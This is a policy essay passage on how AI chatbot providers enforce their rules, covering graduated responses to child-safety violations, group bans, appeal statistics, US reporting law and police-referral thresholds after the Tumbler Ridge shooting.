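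A warning also provides evidence, because abusers may be more likely than innocent users to set off the same flag again. Suppose a service warns 1,000 users, of whom 100 are misusing it. If 60% of the abusers and 5% of the innocent users set off the flag again within a month, the second group of flagged users contains 60 abusers and 45 innocent people. The share who are abusers has risen from 10% to 57%. But this works only if innocent users can tell what to change. A careers adviser whose ordinary work sets off the classifier will keep setting it off. If half of the innocent users are in that position, the share rises only to about 11%.

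### OpenAI's ladder for child safety

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced a graduated response to ChatGPT users who try to find sexual material involving children. Newsroom America reports these steps:

1. ChatGPT interrupts the attempt with a warning, explains the consequences and points the user towards help.
2. OpenAI removes the flagged conversation and pauses the user's access for 24 hours, though specialist support stays available.
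3. Repeated violations may lead to longer restrictions.
4. Eventually OpenAI may close the account or report the user to the authorities.

Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026) describes the final step as permanent removal.

This looks milder than the 2025 rule under which OpenAI reported and banned everyone who uploaded or requested such material. The two rules can be compatible if the warning is for people who search for material, while an upload still leads straight to a ban and a report. But much depends on which requests now lead only to a warning.

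There is a reasonable case for starting gently. Someone looking for the first time may stop if the service offers help, and a ban would remove that chance. OpenAI took advice from organisations that work to prevent abuse, and Joel Scanlan of the University of Tasmania independently evaluated a trial of the messages. The drawback is that a determined offender learns what ChatGPT can detect and keeps their account. That seems acceptable after one search, but not after an upload, because the picture may show a child who is still in danger.

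The software will also flag some people who have done nothing wrong, such as a survivor trying to find out whether images of their own abuse are still online. For that person, an accusation followed by a day's lockout would be cruel. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have jointly commissioned guidance from the Tech Coalition, an industry group, on how AI systems should respond to people who disclose abuse. OpenAI should also keep a secure copy of each conversation it removes so that a reviewer can check it on appeal.

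OpenAI is building a similar series of escalating responses to violence. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence or on seriously hurting another person, and that OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats. *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* (Moon, 2026) describes an intermediate step for teenagers, in which OpenAI notifies parents with linked accounts when their child has broken its rules on violence. Telling a parent can help more than showing a warning and does less harm than calling the police, unless the teenager is afraid of that parent. Reviewers should therefore be able to withhold the alert.

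### Innocent members of a flagged group

Removing a whole group of accounts is quick but often wrong. In the earlier example of a suspicious group with 2,000 accounts, 400 were abusive, so removing all of them would punish 1,600 innocent people. Forty accounts that share a payment card may belong to a distiller, but they may also belong to a school that pays for forty teachers. If one of Lena Brandt's colleagues sold access to an account, removing the whole group could cut off Lena too.

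A shared feature is stronger evidence of misuse when few honest accounts share it. Many honest accounts share a payment card, but very few share a card, a sign-up time and a 900-word template that they each send hundreds of times. If the evidence against an account in the group remains weak, the service can slow its traffic or ask its owner to pass a check, as Facebook did with suspected members of fake-Like networks.

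The same problem arises when thousands of people reach a model through one company's app. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* asks developers to attach a "safety identifier", a code identifying one end user, to each request. OpenAI can then trace abuse to that user, so one person's misuse is less likely to cut off the app's other users. Under its 2025 rule, OpenAI first gives the developer a chance to ban the person, and bans the developer if the problem persists.

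The guide recommends making the code by hashing an email address or username. This is a weak pseudonym because outsiders can hash likely addresses and usernames and look for a match. A random code would protect users better and work just as well for tracing, provided the developer keeps the record linking codes to accounts.

### Telling other companies

A banned abuser can open an account with a competitor the same day, so companies have good reason to warn one another. OpenAI recently joined Lantern, a Tech Coalition programme in which platforms exchange signals about child sexual exploitation.

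Sharing signals between companies can also spread a mistake. Suppose one company wrongly bans a man and passes on his email address, and four others ban him because of it. A reviewer at a sixth company could then mistake the five bans for independent evidence, though they all stem from the first company's decision. A company that receives a signal should treat it as a tip and look for misuse on its own service before acting. The sender should say whether a human reviewer confirmed the case and be able to withdraw the signal if an appeal succeeds.

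### What to tell the account holder

A user can't contest a ban without knowing what it is for, but a full explanation would help abusers avoid the next one. A notice can give the category of rule, the dates of the activity, whether a person reviewed it, how long the penalty lasts and how to appeal. It should leave out the score, the threshold and the clue that connected the accounts. Lena's notice might read: "We have paused your account until Friday because its activity between 3 and 9 March resembled attempts to copy our models. Software made this decision. To ask for a review, tell us what you use the service for."

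A distiller could learn little from one such notice except that the provider had detected the activity. But a distiller with thousands of accounts could compare notices, so the provider should use the same wording for every account flagged for the same category of misuse, whichever detector flagged it.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that in most enforcement, the company deals directly with the user and makes clear that they have crossed a line. The EU's Digital Services Act is more specific. It requires services that host users' content to give reasons when they restrict that content or suspend an account, and to disclose whether software made the decision. It exempts deceptive commercial content sent in high volumes from this requirement. The Act applies to only some features of a chatbot. For example, Anthropic publishes reports under it for certain parts of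 Claude.ai.

Some notices to users have to wait, because telling a user about a police referral could endanger the person they threatened or give the user time to destroy evidence.

### What appeal figures leave out

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, or about 7,900 a day. In the same period it received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans. Those figures work out as follows:

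- Users appealed about 3.6% of the bans.
- Anthropic reversed about 3.3% of the bans that users appealed.
- It reversed about 0.12% of all bans.

It would be a mistake to read the last figure as an error rate. Many people who lose an account unfairly never appeal. Some don't see the notice, some expect to lose, and some simply open a new account or switch to a competitor. Those who do appeal may fail because the reviewer sees the same misleading evidence as before. The number of wrongful bans therefore depends on two rates that nobody outside the company knows:

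| Share of wrongly banned users who appeal | Share of their appeals that succeed | Wrongful bans implied by 1,700 reversals | Share of all bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | about 3,800 | 0.3% |
| 10% | 70% | about 24,000 | 1.7% |
| 3% | 50% | about 113,000 | 7.8% |

The reversal rate for appeals can overstate the share of bans that were wrong, because people with a strong case are probably more likely to appeal. The 1.45 million total also combines bans for misuse with bans for breaking Anthropic's commercial terms or using Claude from a country it doesn't serve. If most of the banned accounts were fake accounts created in bulk, a small overall error rate could hide a much larger one among real customers.

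A provider could measure its errors by drawing 1,000 bans at random and having each rechecked by a reviewer who wasn't involved and doesn't know the outcome. If 20 were wrong, the true error rate would probably be between about 1% and 3%. Sampling each type of violation separately would show which bans are most often wrong. At 20 minutes per account, reviewing 1,000 accounts would take perhaps 300 hours, which is small for a company that handles 52,000 appeals in six months.

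### When US law requires or allows a report

US law treats child sexual abuse material differently from threats of violence. Providers must report apparent abuse material to NCMEC, which passes the reports to the police. Since 2024, a provider with at least 100 million monthly users can be fined up to $850,000 the first time it deliberately fails to report, and up to $1 million if it does so again. Anthropic reported 5,005 pieces of content to NCMEC in the second half of 2025.

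US law doesn't require providers to search for child sexual abuse material. If it did, courts could treat the search as the government's own, which would normally need a warrant. Human review also affects what the police may do next. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled that an investigator should have got a warrant before opening images that Google's software had matched to known abuse images but no Google employee had looked at.

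The law permits providers to report threats but does not impose a comparable duty to do so. Under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, a provider may give the authorities the contents of a user's communications if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. Congress wrote the Act with email in mind, and how far it covers conversations with a chatbot is unsettled.

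Companies' own policies can be broader. Anthropic's privacy policy, as quoted in *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026), allows disclosure that the company believes is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to people or property. That wording requires neither an emergency nor a risk to life, so the company's reviewers have a lot of discretion.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

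On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then died by suicide. About 25 others were injured, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025.

The Associated Press article *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reports that OpenAI's abuse detection had identified the account for "furtherance of violent activities". The company considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police but decided the case did not meet its threshold, which The Republic gives as an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. The Republic also reports that OpenAI had found no credible or imminent planning.

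*Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson, a US law firm critical of OpenAI, says that about a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to call the police, but the company's leaders decided against it.

Much depended on the word "imminent". The attack came about eight months after the ban, so even a reviewer who had known the date might have decided it was too far off to count. A rule like this suits a threat to attack a school tomorrow, but it works poorly when someone moves towards violence over months, a case in which a provider might see the signs well before anyone else.

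The ban didn't keep the attacker off ChatGPT either. CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the second account only after police released the attacker's name. Removing an account can therefore leave a provider knowing less about a dangerous person.

### How OpenAI's referral rule changed

On 26 February O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister about the Tumbler Ridge case. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that the company had already loosened its criteria for police referrals "several months ago", to allow for users who may never discuss the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT. It adds that, under the newer rule, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June. The company didn't answer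 questions about exactly when the rule changed.

If "several months" is accurate, the change came before the shooting. OpenAI then had a record of the account and a rule that covered it, but apparently nobody applied the rule to the account. A provider that lowers its threshold for violence should recheck the serious cases it has recently closed. The number should be manageable because reviewers have already singled these cases out, and the people in them are among the most likely to be dangerous.

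OpenAI also promised direct contact with Canadian police and better detection of users who evade bans, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises Canada tighter safety protocols*. OpenAI's April policy still refers to an "imminent and credible" risk, but mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. How flexible the policy is depends on how reviewers interpret "imminent", so outsiders can't easily tell how much has changed.

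British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September. Owen (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, quotes the province's claim that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". A call could have prevented it, but officers might also have visited in June, found no grounds for an arrest and left. The province's attorney general says OpenAI would not give the provincial government the shooter's conversations (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Without them, the public can't judge whether OpenAI had a bad rule or misapplied a reasonable one.

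### Referrals since the shooting

OpenAI says that the more than 200 referrals it made between July and September 2026 are helping to disrupt violent plots, and it links to two news reports as support. Rijo notes that the company didn't break the total down by country or type of threat, or disclose how many cases led to an arrest.

One referral concerned a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, accused of telling ChatGPT over two months about plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. Police therefore arrested him around 20 June, so the referral would belong to the previous quarter. He denies guilt through his lawyer, who says OpenAI handed over only his messages, without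 ChatGPT's replies. The replies could show whether he was planning a crime or playing out a story that the chatbot had helped to write.

Anthropic has made at least two referrals since August. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, describes both:

- On a Friday in August, a user in San Francisco told Claude that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic banned the account and told the police the following Tuesday. The man said he had been joking, and police had not arrested or charged him by 4 September.
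- On 26 September, a woman in Florida wrote that she would "shoot up" the county sheriff's office, and the next night that she had a new gun. Software flagged the messages, Anthropic's reviewers read them and the company told the police. Deputies arrested her, and she faces a felony charge. She told them she used AI like a diary.

The delay in San Francisco is hard to reconcile with an emergency. If Anthropic thought the man might attack its staff, nearly four days was too long, and if it didn't, it had weaker grounds for calling the police. The company was also judging a threat against its own chief executive, so someone outside it would have been better placed to decide, or at least to check the decision afterwards.

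In the Florida case, a court may have to consider whether typing a threat to a chatbot counts as making it to anyone, when the only people known to have read it were the company's reviewers. Brinsa doesn't think Anthropic should have stayed silent in either case, but objects that it hasn't published who decides, how quickly, or by what threshold.

### Should the bar for telling the police be lower?

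The argument for a lower bar is that the police can find out things a provider can't, such as whether the user owns a gun or has been violent before. An ambiguous conversation may look very different in light of that information. A provider that waits for a stated target, weapon and date will miss attackers who keep those details to themselves.

The argument against it begins with how many people write violent things and never act on them. Suppose 20 of a service's 100 million users will attempt a serious attack in the next year, and ten of them write something alarming to the chatbot. Suppose 10,000 harmless users write something equally alarming, because they are angry, ill, joking or working on a novel. All the figures here are invented:

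| What the provider refers | Attackers | Harmless people | Share who are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a stated target, means and time | 3 | 50 | 5.7% |
| An alarming message plus a sign of preparation | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| Any alarming message | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |

The middle rule finds five more attackers than the strictest rule but sends the police to 950 more harmless people, or 190 for each additional attacker. Moving from the middle rule to the loosest sends the police to 4,500 more harmless people for each additional attacker. If a missed attack does 500 times as much harm as a needless police visit, the middle rule passes the cost-benefit test used earlier for examining accounts, but the loosest does not. If a missed attack does only 100 times as much harm, only the strictest rule passes.

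Whether a provider should refer an account to the police therefore depends partly on how the police will respond. A phone call or a visit from an officer trained in mental health is much less harmful than an armed raid, so a provider can set a lower bar for referral where it knows the police will respond calmly. It should be more cautious about referrals to countries where the police mistreat suspects. OpenAI has said that referring people too often could distress a young person if officers turn up unannounced.

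The formula also leaves out people who stop confiding in chatbots for fear of the police. Someone with violent thoughts may be safer describing them to a chatbot that urges them to get help than keeping quiet. Nobody has measured how many people would keep quiet if the threshold for reporting were lower, so it is hard to know how much weight this objection deserves. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026), by a Canadian law professor, argues for making companies disclose more about their practices instead of pushing them to report more users.

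On balance, the middle rule is better for cases involving violence. It relies on signs of preparation, such as buying a weapon or studying a particular building, which are concrete enough for reviewers to judge consistently, and it doesn't require the attack to be imminent. The choice would be easier to defend with real numbers in the table. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027, but hasn't promised to include the outcomes of its referrals.

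To collect those outcomes, a provider needs to ask the police what they found. It should send them both sides of the conversation, along with any doubts its reviewers had. If the police find no threat, the provider should reconsider the ban, correct anything it told other companies, and tell the user what it disclosed and to whom.
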